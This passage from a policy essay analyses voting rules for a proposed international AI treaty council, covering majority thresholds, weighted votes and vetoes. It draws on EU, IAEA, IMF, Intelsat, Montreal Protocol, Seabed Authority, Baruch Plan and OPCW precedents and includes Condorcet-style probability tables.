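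Adding reverse consensus to the draft AI treaties would not be enough for them to pass this test. On the fifteen-seat council, the two-thirds rule for appointing the Director-General would let six members keep the post vacant, even though the same six could not stop a finding once a report existed. In the US–China draft, either government alone could leave the post empty. It would help if, for example, the previous office-holder or a named deputy served until the council agreed on a successor. Appointing the testers raises the same problem. Citizens of the disputing states may not sit on a WTO panel unless both sides agree, but a similar ban for AI would exclude many of the people who know how to test these systems.

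An AI report also depends on access to the model, which gives the accused state a way to obstruct the process that a losing state in a trade case mostly lacks. Trade measures are usually public laws or tariffs, which a panel can read without the respondent's help. If an AI developer refuses access, the testers may have no report for states to adopt by reverse consensus. So the treaty also needs a default for refused or delayed access, such as a provisional halt if testers have not had access within a set number of days. This would put pressure on the developer, but it would also tempt testers to ask for more access than they need.

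An AI treaty also needs a rule for appeals that are never decided. WTO members are discussing whether to make panel reports final. The treaty could instead allow appeals but keep the finding in force until the appeal is decided, or let the original report take effect if the appeal is not decided within, say, thirty days. Under either rule, the accused state could not block a finding by appealing to a body that has no members.

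The leading developer states would probably not accept decisions this automatic. A state that loses at the WTO can keep its tariff and accept retaliation, yet the United States still came to regard the system as a threat to its sovereignty. A halt to frontier training would do far more harm to a state and begin sooner. One compromise would use reverse consensus only to open an investigation and impose a short provisional halt, and require a positive vote to extend the halt. The accused state could not then block the first halt alone, but its accuser would need other states' support to extend it.

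## Setting the size of the majority

If starting or extending a halt requires a positive vote, the treaty has to specify how many votes are enough. On the fifteen-seat council, the plausible numbers are eight (a simple majority), ten (two-thirds), twelve (three-quarters, rounded up) and all fifteen.

Economists usually start from a trade-off that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Each extra vote that a proposal needs adds to the time and effort of deciding, because its supporters have to win over more people. It also lowers the risk that a decision harms someone who voted against it. The best requirement minimises the sum of the decision-making effort and the expected harm. Buchanan and Tullock argued that unanimity would be best if deciding took no time or effort.

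*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) applies this trade-off to states. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), Posner and Sykes expect states with similar interests to accept low majorities and states with very unequal stakes to want high ones. The stakes in an AI treaty are about as unequal as in any treaty, so the leading developer states would probably insist on a high requirement. They could also cite precedent, because security organisations use unanimity more often than other organisations do.

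The trade-off fits a capability finding poorly in one respect, because it counts the harm from proposals that pass but not the harm when a proposal fails and a real crossing goes unrecognized. Unanimity would protect the accused state from the other members but leave them exposed to that state's AI system.

### What majority voting does to speed

The best evidence on how voting rules affect speed comes from the European Union. Its treaties specify whether the Council, where national governments vote, decides a matter by unanimity or by qualified majority, so researchers can compare how long proposals take under each rule.

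Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, examined every proposal for binding EU legislation from 1984 to 1994. They measured the time from the European Commission's proposal to the Council's decision, using a method that could include pending proposals. The two factors with by far the largest effects were qualified majority voting, which shortened that time, and a role for the European Parliament, which lengthened it.

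Their explanation can be illustrated with seven governments ordered by how strict a law they want. Under unanimity, an existing law that lies between the first and seventh governments' positions cannot change, because any change would make at least one government worse off. When five votes are enough, the law is stuck only if it lies between the third and fifth positions. Supporters of a change then have fewer holdouts to win over with side payments and package deals, which take time to negotiate.

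Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) covered a longer period, with 1,262 proposals made between 1974 and 1995 for directives, which set a goal and leave each country to choose the means. He concluded that the reforms of 1987 and 1992, which extended majority voting but also gave Parliament a larger role, had slowed lawmaking overall. The median wait had already fallen from 1,177 days to 236 between 1974 and 1978, a period when most scholars thought an informal national veto had paralysed the Council. Speed can evidently change a great deal without a change to the formal voting rule.

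Later research also found that majority voting speeds up EU decisions, but the size of the effect is less certain. Golub's *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (2007) found serious flaws in four earlier studies of speed, but its corrected model still showed that qualified majority voting sped up the most important laws. König (2007) analysed all Commission proposals from 1984 to 1999 and found that majority voting sped up decisions even as EU lawmaking slowed down overall.

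Across 30 international organisations between 1980 and 2011, those with more majority voting increased their output of decisions more in the long run. But output tended to fall in the short run when an organisation dominated by consensus moved towards majority voting. A survey that Forethought cites found that staff of international organisations rate consensus bodies as worse at solving problems.

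A low majority requirement can speed up decisions even if no vote is held. Kleine (2008) points out in *All Roads Lead Away from Rome?* that EU governments almost never vote and seek unanimous agreement instead. A government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle beforehand. Governments have less room to settle on whether an AI system has crossed a threshold, because the answer is yes or no and can't be softened, as a draft law can, until the last opponent accepts it.

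All of these waiting times would be too long for an AI treaty. Even 236 days is longer than AI models took in 2026 to progress from the British institute's small test network to its hardest range.

### A finding as a judgment of fact

Most votes settle whose interests prevail. A vote on whether an AI capability threshold has been crossed also has a correct answer, so the size of the majority affects how often the council is right.

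The basic result is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785. Suppose that voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half. A simple majority is then right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

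Suppose each of the fifteen governments is right 70% of the time, whether or not the system has reached the trigger. If it has, the probability that at least *m* of them vote yes is

P = Σ C(15, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to 15,

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k governments out of fifteen. Swapping 0.7 and 0.3 gives the probability of a false alarm.

| Yes votes needed | Council declares a true crossing | Council misses a true crossing | False alarm when there is no crossing |
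|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 9 | 86.9% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 27.8% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 29.7% | 70.3% | 0.01% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 99.5% | Practically zero |

Moving from eight votes to ten raises the rate of missed crossings by about 23 percentage points and lowers the rate of false alarms by less than five. A government that thinks a proposed finding is as likely to be right as wrong should therefore want ten votes only if it considers a false alarm at least about five times as bad as a missed crossing. The case for ten votes is stronger if members often propose findings without good grounds. If only one proposal in six concerned a real crossing, ten votes would be about as good as eight for a government that minded both errors equally.

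A two-thirds rule also discards a lot of information. On these assumptions, a vote of nine to six is about 13 times as likely when the system has reached the trigger as when it has not, but the finding fails under a two-thirds rule.

Better evidence helps more than any adjustment to the majority. If each government were right 80% of the time instead of 70%, a ten-vote rule would catch 94% of true crossings, with almost no false alarms. But if every government gets the same test report, which is the obvious way to improve accuracy, a flaw in the test could mislead all of them at once.

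### When states do not judge independently

Fifteen votes may not represent fifteen judgments, because states share evidence and allies often follow each other. A state with a financial or strategic interest may also vote the same way whatever the evidence shows. The model can include the effects of alliances and interests.

| Council members | True crossing declared, 8 votes needed | True crossing declared, 10 votes needed | False alarm, 8 votes needed | False alarm, 10 votes needed |
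|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen judge independently | 95% | 72% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Five allies share one judgment | 81% | 68% | 19% | 4.5% |
| Two states always vote no | 83% | 42% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Five states always vote no | 38% | 3% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

An alliance that votes together strengthens the case for a two-thirds rule. If five allies vote together, requiring ten of fifteen votes instead of eight raises the rate of missed crossings by about 14 percentage points and lowers the rate of false alarms by about the same amount. States that always vote no weaken the case for two-thirds. If the United States and China both opposed every finding, a two-thirds rule would miss most true crossings even if the other thirteen governments judged honestly. The right majority depends partly on whether the drafters expect more trouble from governments biased toward finding a crossing or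 from those biased against it.

Governments may also vote against their own evidence for tactical reasons. *Convicting the Innocent* (Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that this can make unanimity worse at avoiding false alarms, its one apparent strength. Under unanimity, a yes vote changes the result only if everyone else has also voted yes. A government with mild doubts might therefore assume that the fourteen others have seen convincing evidence, and vote yes too. If the others reason the same way, the council can approve a finding that many of its members privately doubt.

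Suppose all the governments on the fifteen-seat council start from even odds that the threshold has been crossed, consider both errors equally bad and vote tactically in this way. Under unanimity, the council then declares about 52% of true crossings and raises a false alarm about 21% of the time. It does better on both measures under a simple majority, at 95% and 5%, where a government that wants the right answer has no reason to vote against its own evidence. With a ten-vote rule, the figures are 86% and 6%.

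The result depends on every voter wanting the correct answer and voting without learning what the others know. Governments on a council would share information before voting, which weakens the result. An accused state that wanted to protect its developer would vote no, so the more likely failure of unanimity in an AI treaty is still that a real crossing goes undeclared.

### How the IAEA Board voted on Iran

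The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its 35-member Board of Governors votes on whether a state has broken its obligations, which makes it the closest working equivalent to a council that would vote on AI findings.

Each governor on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has one vote. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, but most other decisions, including findings of non-compliance, need only a majority of members present and voting. Two-thirds of the Board is a quorum. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes the agency's statute.

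The IAEA Board first found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, according to Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005). RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, noted at the time that the Board usually adopted resolutions by consensus. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) took the split as a sign that there was no international consensus. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, responded to a similar point in an interview that the IAEA published, saying that unanimity would have been better but the decision was still valid.

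The 2005 resolution put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. On 4 February 2006, the Board voted to report Iran by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions (Iran Watch, *IAEA*, 2006). Five states that had abstained in September 2005, including China and Russia, voted yes. The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions.

The second finding came on 12 June 2025, after an investigation begun in 2018 into uranium traces at undeclared sites. According to the German broadcaster DW, 19 members voted for it, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the bombing. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

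On 20 November 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to urge Iran to cooperate fully. Iran responded by formally ending an agreement on how inspections would resume at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to tell Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution*). On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

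The September vote has had little effect. Russia and China opposed it and can veto any action by the Security Council. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites in mid-November.

A simple majority made these decisions possible, since under consensus a single opponent could have blocked any of them. But the Board still acted slowly. The second investigation took about seven years to produce a finding, and the Board waited almost 15 months more before reporting Iran to the Security Council. A four-month delay in 2005 and 2006 had at least won over China and Russia, but a test of an AI system's capabilities could stop being useful in less time than that.

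Board members also don't appear to vote like independent jurors. The Board's elected membership changes every year, yet between June 2024 and November 2025 four resolutions on Iran received 20, 19, 19 and 19 votes. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) and *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024) give the first two counts. China and Russia voted no each time. According to the list of supporters in *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025), the United States, nine of its NATO allies, Australia, Japan and South Korea cast 13 of the 19 votes for the June 2025 finding. Nineteen votes from such a group are weaker confirmation than 19 separate judgments would be, although allies can agree because the evidence is good.

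### Two-thirds of what?

The Iran votes also show how much depends on whether abstentions count.

| Board vote | For–against–abstained | Yes votes as a share of votes cast | Yes votes as a share of all 35 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22–1–12 | 96% | 63% |
| February 2006 | 27–3–5 | 90% | 77% |
| June 2025 | 19–3–11 | 86% | 54% |
| November 2025 | 19–3–12 | 86% | 54% |
| June 2026 | 21–3–10 | 88% | 60% |
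| September 2026 | 23–3–8 | 88% | 66% |

If the Board had needed two-thirds or even three-quarters of the votes cast, all six resolutions would still have passed. If it had needed two-thirds of all members, or 24 votes, only the February 2006 resolution would have passed. Both findings of non-compliance would have failed, and the September 2026 report would have fallen one vote short.

Governments that depend on American or Chinese technology would be at least as tempted to abstain under an AI treaty. A fifteen-seat council split like the Board in June 2025 might produce eight votes in favour, one against and six abstentions, which is a large majority of the votes cast but two votes short of two-thirds of the council. If the majority is calculated from votes cast, a government can abstain without blocking the finding. But a small group could then impose a halt while most of the council abstained.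 A second condition, such as yes votes from at least half of all members, would prevent this.

An ordinary qualified majority in the Council of the EU requires the support of 55% of member states, which means 15 of the 27, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Both shares refer to the whole membership, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A blocking coalition must also include at least four states, which stops three large countries from defeating a proposal on population alone.

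Population would be an odd second test for an AI treaty, since the United States has only about 4% of the world's people. The EU's practice of varying the majority by who makes the proposal would transfer better. Proposals from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief need 55% of states, and others need 72%. An AI treaty could similarly require fewer votes when independent testers have reported a crossing than when a government alleges one without such a report. On the fifteen-seat council, the EU's percentages would mean nine votes with a report and eleven without. In the jury model with independent voters, requiring nine votes catches 87% of true crossings with 1.5% false alarms, while requiring eleven catches only 52% but almost eliminates false alarms.

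EU governments accept being outvoted on much ordinary legislation, but they still require unanimity on tax and security. A halt to frontier training would affect national security more directly than most EU laws, and it would bind governments that trust each other much less than EU members do.

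## Deciding whether some states' votes count for more

The EU's population test is a mild form of weighting, because a large country's support counts more towards meeting it than a small country's. Other organisations give some members more votes. According to Forethought's overview, about a fifth of international organisations did this in the decades after the Second World War, with development banks and commodity organisations as the main examples.

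Powerful states ask for weighted votes because equal votes let members that pay and risk little outvote those that pay most. Weighting votes can also raise money. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) describes a model by Blomberg and Broz in which rich countries fund the International Monetary Fund more willingly when contributions bring votes. Weaker states resist because weighted voting makes an existing inequality permanent and binds them to decisions they can barely influence. Developing countries campaigned against it in the 1960s and 1970s.

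There is a fair case for both weighted and equal votes on whether an AI threshold has been crossed. The United States and China would bear most of the losses from a halt, which favors giving them more votes, but a missed crossing could harm every member, which favors counting all votes equally.

### The American block at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Each of its 191 members has a quota loosely based on the size of its economy. The quota determines how much the member pays in and most of its votes. The IMF's treaty divides 5.502% of all votes equally among the members and distributes the rest by quota. In April 2025 the United States had 831,394 votes and Tuvalu had 1,477, according to the IMF (2025). Nearly all of Tuvalu's votes came from the equal share.

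Most decisions need a majority of the votes cast. The most important ones, including any change to the quotas, need 85% of the total voting power. The United States holds 16.49%, which leaves the other 190 members with 83.51%, too little to pass these decisions without it. The treaty names no veto holder, and no other member can block these decisions alone. Japan, China and Germany could block them together, with 17.5%.

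The required majority has risen as the American share of the votes has fallen. The original treaty, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, let four-fifths of the voting power change the quotas. On the quotas listed in 1944, the United States would have had about 28% of the votes, more than the 20% it needed to block a change. Its present share would be too small to block a four-fifths vote alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), the United States chose to lower its share, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment, while protecting its veto over major decisions.

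Because the 85% is a share of all votes, not just those cast, a member can also block by doing nothing. Amendments to the treaty take effect only when three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the voting power, have accepted them, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. The IMF's governors adopted one amendment in December 2010, but the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect the following month. A finding that an AI capability threshold had been crossed would be useless if it had to wait for a legislature in this way.

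Voting weights also go out of date. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but it still has only 6.08% of the IMF's votes, and changing that requires American consent. The Congressional Research Service says many observers think China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes, partly out of frustration over its IMF votes. Shares of AI capacity could shift much faster than shares of the world economy, so an AI treaty with weighted votes would have to update the weights automatically.

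A less familiar clause in the IMF's treaty may be more useful to a drafter. When members vote on waiving the conditions for using the fund's money, or on restricting a member that misuses it, countries that have borrowed lose votes and countries whose currencies the fund has lent out gain them. The adjustment is one vote per 400,000 special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account, up to a quarter of a member's quota-based votes. An AI treaty could similarly reduce the accused state's weight in a vote about its own system.

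### Intelsat's falling requirement

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a satellite communications network, had to get its dominant member to share some control. Each participant's votes matched its share of the costs. The United States had 61 of the 100 votes, according to the annex in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany had 6.1 each, and fifteen smaller participants had the remaining 18.4.

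Intelsat's committee tried to act unanimously. If it failed, a simple majority could decide routine business, so the United States, with 61 of the 100 votes, could decide it alone. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and satellite launches, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in all. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so they could not pass any of these without the United States.

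The 12.5 votes gave the Europeans some protection. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes together, so the United States needed at least 4 more from Europe. If the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement for certain decisions on satellite types, budgets, contracts and launches fell to the largest member's votes plus 8.5. The United States could then go ahead with Canada, Australia and Japan, even if every European member objected. The Europeans couldn't prevent this by staying away, because the quorum was also the largest member's votes plus 8.5.

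The falling vote requirement would be useful in an AI treaty. The fifteen-seat council could require ten votes for a finding at first, then eight if it had not decided within, say, two weeks. Opponents could still demand better evidence, but they would gain less from delay.

Intelsat's voting weights would work poorly for AI findings. Its rule protected the largest member at every stage and wore down opposition from the smaller ones, but the member holding out against an AI finding is likely to be one of the largest. The United States also had the technology to build a satellite system without the others, who accepted its dominance in exchange for a share in the system. A halt offers no comparable share in a product, only a lower risk.

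### Majorities in separate groups

Concurrent majorities can protect a group of states without giving any member extra votes. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting ozone-damaging chemicals, has used both concurrent majorities and weighted voting. If its parties cannot reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind even the states that voted against them.

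At first, the two-thirds majority also had to include states that accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the most weight to the states with the most to cut. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced that test with two majorities, one among the developing countries that qualify for slower deadlines and one among all other parties. Since then, neither group has been able to impose tighter limits on the other, and a country's consumption has not affected the weight of its vote.

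The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, uses smaller groups. Its council has 36 members, and a 1994 agreement creates three chambers of four members each, for major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters. Most of the developing countries on the council form a fourth chamber. If consensus fails, a decision of substance generally needs two-thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any chamber can block it. Three of the investor states can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support. Applications to explore for minerals follow a separate rule, under which silence can count as approval.

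Forethought's overview, a self-described rough research note, oversimplifies when it attributes the American absence from the Seabed Authority to the lack of weighted voting. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, which guaranteed it a seat among the consumers if it joined, but the Senate has never approved the treaty. A legislature may still withhold approval after concessions on voting have satisfied the country's negotiators.

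The two treaties also differ in how a chamber can block a decision, which would matter a great deal for AI if the United States and China formed a chamber of their own. Under the Montreal wording, a finding would need a majority in favour within the chamber, so if both voted, either could stop it by voting against. Under the Seabed wording, only a majority against would stop the finding, so both would have to oppose it. If the United States opposed a finding about an American system and China supported it, the finding would fail under the Montreal wording but could pass under the Seabed wording.

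The Seabed wording still lets the United States and China protect each other by both opposing a finding, which they might well do if it halted training everywhere. A larger chamber would make that harder. If the fifteen-seat council's five permanent members formed the chamber, three of them would have to oppose a finding to stop it this way, so the United States and China would need at least one of Britain, France or Russia to join them.

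### Choosing weights for AI

If negotiators still wanted weighted votes, they would have to decide what to base the weights on. Computing power is the obvious candidate because it is closest to what the treaty would restrict. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are approximate because the dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers and companies have built many more since.

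The table compares this with other possible weights. It assumes that every country is a member and votes. Budget contributions are to the regular UN budget for 2025 to 2027.

| Basis for votes | United States | China | Who could stop a finding that needs two-thirds of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 75% | About 15% | The United States alone |
| GDP | About 26% | About 18% | The two together |
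| UN budget contributions | 22% | 20% | The two together |
| IMF voting shares | 16% | 6% | Neither alone, nor the two together |
| Population | About 4% | About 17% | Neither alone, nor the two together |

Weighting votes by computing power would give about nine-tenths of them to the two states most likely to be accused. The United States could, on its own, reject any finding about an American system and adopt one about a Chinese system, whereas China could do neither. Even with only 60% of the votes, the United States could still block every finding, though it would need some support from other states to adopt one. China would therefore have little reason to join.

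Such weights would also reward the wrong behaviour, since a country could gain votes by building more data centres. They would be hard to calculate too, because governments and companies keep much of their AI capacity secret, whereas commodity organisations can use import and export figures. American companies also own data centres abroad, so the treaty's drafters would have to decide whether to count chips by location or by owner.

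A better argument for computing power is that states with advanced AI industries may understand the evidence better. The jury model can show how much extra weight that would justify. If voters judge independently and want the right answer, a voter who is right with probability *p* should have a weight proportional to

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A government that is right 90% of the time should then have about 2.6 times the weight of one that is right 70% of the time, and a government that is right 95% of the time should have about 3.5 times the weight. So expertise could justify a few extra votes, but not a gap as large as the one between 75% and 1%. It would justify fewer if the expert government has an interest in the answer.

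GDP is easier to measure, but if it set the weights, the required majority would determine which countries could block a finding alone. If a finding needed between about 74% and 82% of the vote, the United States could block it alone but China could not. Above about 82%, either could do so. Negotiators would probably argue as hard over the required majority as over the weights. Weighting by budget contributions would give the two countries nearly equal votes, but it would let a rich state buy influence unless the treaty capped its share. Weighting by population comes closest to counting the people whom a missed crossing could harm, but the United States would almost certainly refuse it because India would get about four times as many votes.

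### Forethought's proposal for a shared project

The most detailed plan for weighted votes in AI is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is modelled on Intelsat. Nine democracies would found an organisation to build AGI and ban frontier training outside it. China would not be a founder, on the assumption that the United States would refuse, but could join later.

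Each state's votes would be proportional to its ownership share. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later investors could buy another 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries that comply with the rules. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could provide alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. No decision of either kind could pass without the United States, but it would need the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders to pass a major one.

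The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits the second condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes, which removes much of the allies' protection. The draft also gives companies ownership shares without votes and does not specify whether those shares count in the total. If they did not, and only the founders held votes, the United States would have 52 out of 67, or 78%, and could make major decisions alone.

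Forethought designed these rules for running a project, not for ruling on a halt. An investor with half the money at stake has a reasonable claim to half the votes on which company gets a contract, but a much weaker claim to half the votes on whether its own system is dangerous. If members need to establish when AI has become AGI, which is the plan's nearest equivalent to such a finding, an expert committee decides instead of a weighted vote. Forethought says the whole plan is unfinished and its details are almost certainly wrong.

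### Would weights keep the powerful states in?

The IMF and Intelsat give some support to the view that powerful states would accept limits on their control if they could block the decisions they cared about most. The United States put more money into each than any other member did, and it accepted such limits in return for that kind of veto. A power with too few votes may set up a rival institution, as China did with its new development bank. Under an AI treaty, such a state could stay outside and continue training, which would do more damage than a rival bank.

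But this evidence comes from organisations that lend money or provide a service. Their largest members want them to act and mostly vote on how, whereas the largest members of an AI treaty would often want the council not to act. If the United States had enough votes to feel reassured, it could probably block findings about its own companies. Giving China enough votes to reassure it as well would bring the council close to the two-member version in the US–China draft.

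Weighted votes could also make honest findings hard to believe. If American votes defeated a finding about an American model, other governments would suspect that the United States had cleared itself. China would call a finding about a Chinese model an attack on a competitor if American votes carried it. The Congressional Research Service reports a similar concern that developing countries may be less willing to borrow from the international lenders or follow their advice if they see them as dominated by the West. An AI treaty would also need developing countries to accept its findings, particularly if developers could move training to a country that did not.

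Weighted votes are therefore easier to justify for the treaty's budget than for its findings. States that fund the testing institute could have more votes on its spending, provided they could not use those votes to deny it the money it needs during an investigation. For findings, equal votes with a Seabed-style chamber would give the leading developer states some joint protection without letting either one clear its own system.

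## Deciding whether any state gets a veto

With a Seabed-style chamber, the United States and China could block a finding only if both opposed it. A veto would let either country block one alone, as each can in the UN Security Council, which has the power to impose sanctions and authorise force.

A substantive decision needs nine of the UN Security Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can defeat it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Nobody can veto a procedural decision, such as whether to hold a meeting. A permanent member can veto sanctions against itself, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on settling it peacefully.

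### What a veto would protect

The main argument for a veto is that a halt depends on the accused state to enforce it. A veto stops the council from ordering a halt that the most important state will ignore.

The other argument for a veto is that leading developer states may not join without one. In 1945 the great powers made clear to smaller states that there would be no UN Charter unless the great powers got a veto. The American government, which rejects international control of AI altogether, would probably want at least as much protection.

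Powerful states have sometimes joined international bodies without getting a veto. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and none has a veto in either. But the IAEA's findings of non-compliance mostly concern states without nuclear weapons, and the great powers no longer relied on chemical weapons when they agreed to ban them. They seem to accept majority votes more readily when the votes will mostly be about other states or about something they can do without. Votes on frontier AI would be about the United States and China themselves, and about a technology neither can do without.

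The argument against a veto is that it protects the state most likely to be accused. It can also protect that state's allies, and a tester or smaller government that expects a veto may not bring a case. A list of veto holders also goes out of date. Copying the Security Council's list would let Russia, Britain and France block findings about systems they did not build. Naming only the United States and China, as one of the MIRI drafts does, would leave out any country that caught up later.

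### Baruch's refusal in 1946

The United States opposed a veto in the international control of atomic weapons when it was the only country that had them. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license the rest. States would agree in advance on penalties for violations such as building a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

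His argument was partly about speed. A state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Under the Charter, any of the five permanent members could veto the punishment.

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, replied that the unanimity of the five powers was the basis of the Security Council's work and that the proposal contradicted the Charter. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) records two more of his objections, that the plan did not place atomic control firmly within the Security Council's system and that it did not begin with a ban on atomic weapons. The order mattered because the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

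On 30 December the commission voted 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included the ban on vetoes. According to Kihss (1946), *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN General Assembly approved the commission's plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, but that vote did not oblige anyone to carry it out. In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device.

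The Soviet leaders may not have wanted a treaty on any terms, so their rejection of the Baruch Plan may be weaker evidence than it seems that a great power will not sign away its veto. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. If they did not, letting the Soviet Union keep its veto would not have produced one.

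Giving up the veto over punishment would also have been a much smaller sacrifice for the United States than for the Soviet Union, because the United States could expect to be in the majority, as the 10–0 vote suggests. In an AI treaty, both leading developer states might expect to lose some votes, so either could end up making Gromyko's argument.

Gromyko made one concession that a drafter could use. Kihss reported that he accepted that the inspection body should decide by majority in appropriate cases. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over punishment, not over each inspection. If a finding automatically starts a halt under an AI treaty, a single vote decides both the finding and the punishment, so a government that wants to control the punishment has to control the finding as well.

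### Who used chemical weapons in Syria

Two international bodies later faced the same question, one with a veto and one without. In 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. OPCW inspectors could already establish that somebody had used a chemical weapon, but they had no mandate to name the attacker. Even Russia, the Syrian government's most powerful ally, voted to create the new team.

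In 2016 the team blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard gas. Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the government's attacks in February 2017. Russia first vetoed the team's renewal on 24 October that year, two days before the team blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Two more attempts to renew it failed in November, and the team closed.

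Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW. Its members try to reach consensus, but if they have not done so after 24 hours, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide.

| Date | Body | Proposal | For–against–abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Renew the team | 11–2–2 | Russia vetoes it |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Renew the team | 11–2–2 | Russia vetoes it |
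| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Renew the team for 30 days | 12–2–1 | Russia vetoes it |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW members | Let the OPCW name attackers | 82–24, abstentions not counted | Passes |

The proposal that passed won 77% of the votes cast, while each failed attempt in the Security Council won about 85%, so the difference in outcome came from the voting rule. The 82 states in favor were only about 42% of the OPCW's 193 members. If the treaty had required two-thirds of all members, the proposal would have needed 129 votes.

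Russia argued that the OPCW was intruding on the Security Council's powers. Russia and its allies also opposed the next year's budget, which paid for the new work, but lost the vote 99 to 27.

The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020, almost two years after the vote. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In later reports, the team blamed the air force for chlorine attacks in 2018 on Saraqib and on Douma, where the gas killed 43 people. It also blamed Islamic State for a mustard attack on Marea in 2015.

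Because no state had a veto at the OPCW, it could say who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but it could do little to make the Syrian government change its behaviour. The government refused to cooperate with its investigators. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Anything stronger, such as binding sanctions, would have had to come from the Security Council, where Russia had a veto. The government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

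An AI treaty could divide the work in the same way, with no veto over the finding and a veto over some or all of the consequences. Other governments could use a finding alone to justify limits on chip exports or on the use of the model, but it would not halt anything in the country that rejected it. It might also be harder to obtain than the OPCW's findings on Syria, because a developer can withhold its model, while the Syrian government could not withhold samples, witnesses and allied intelligence.

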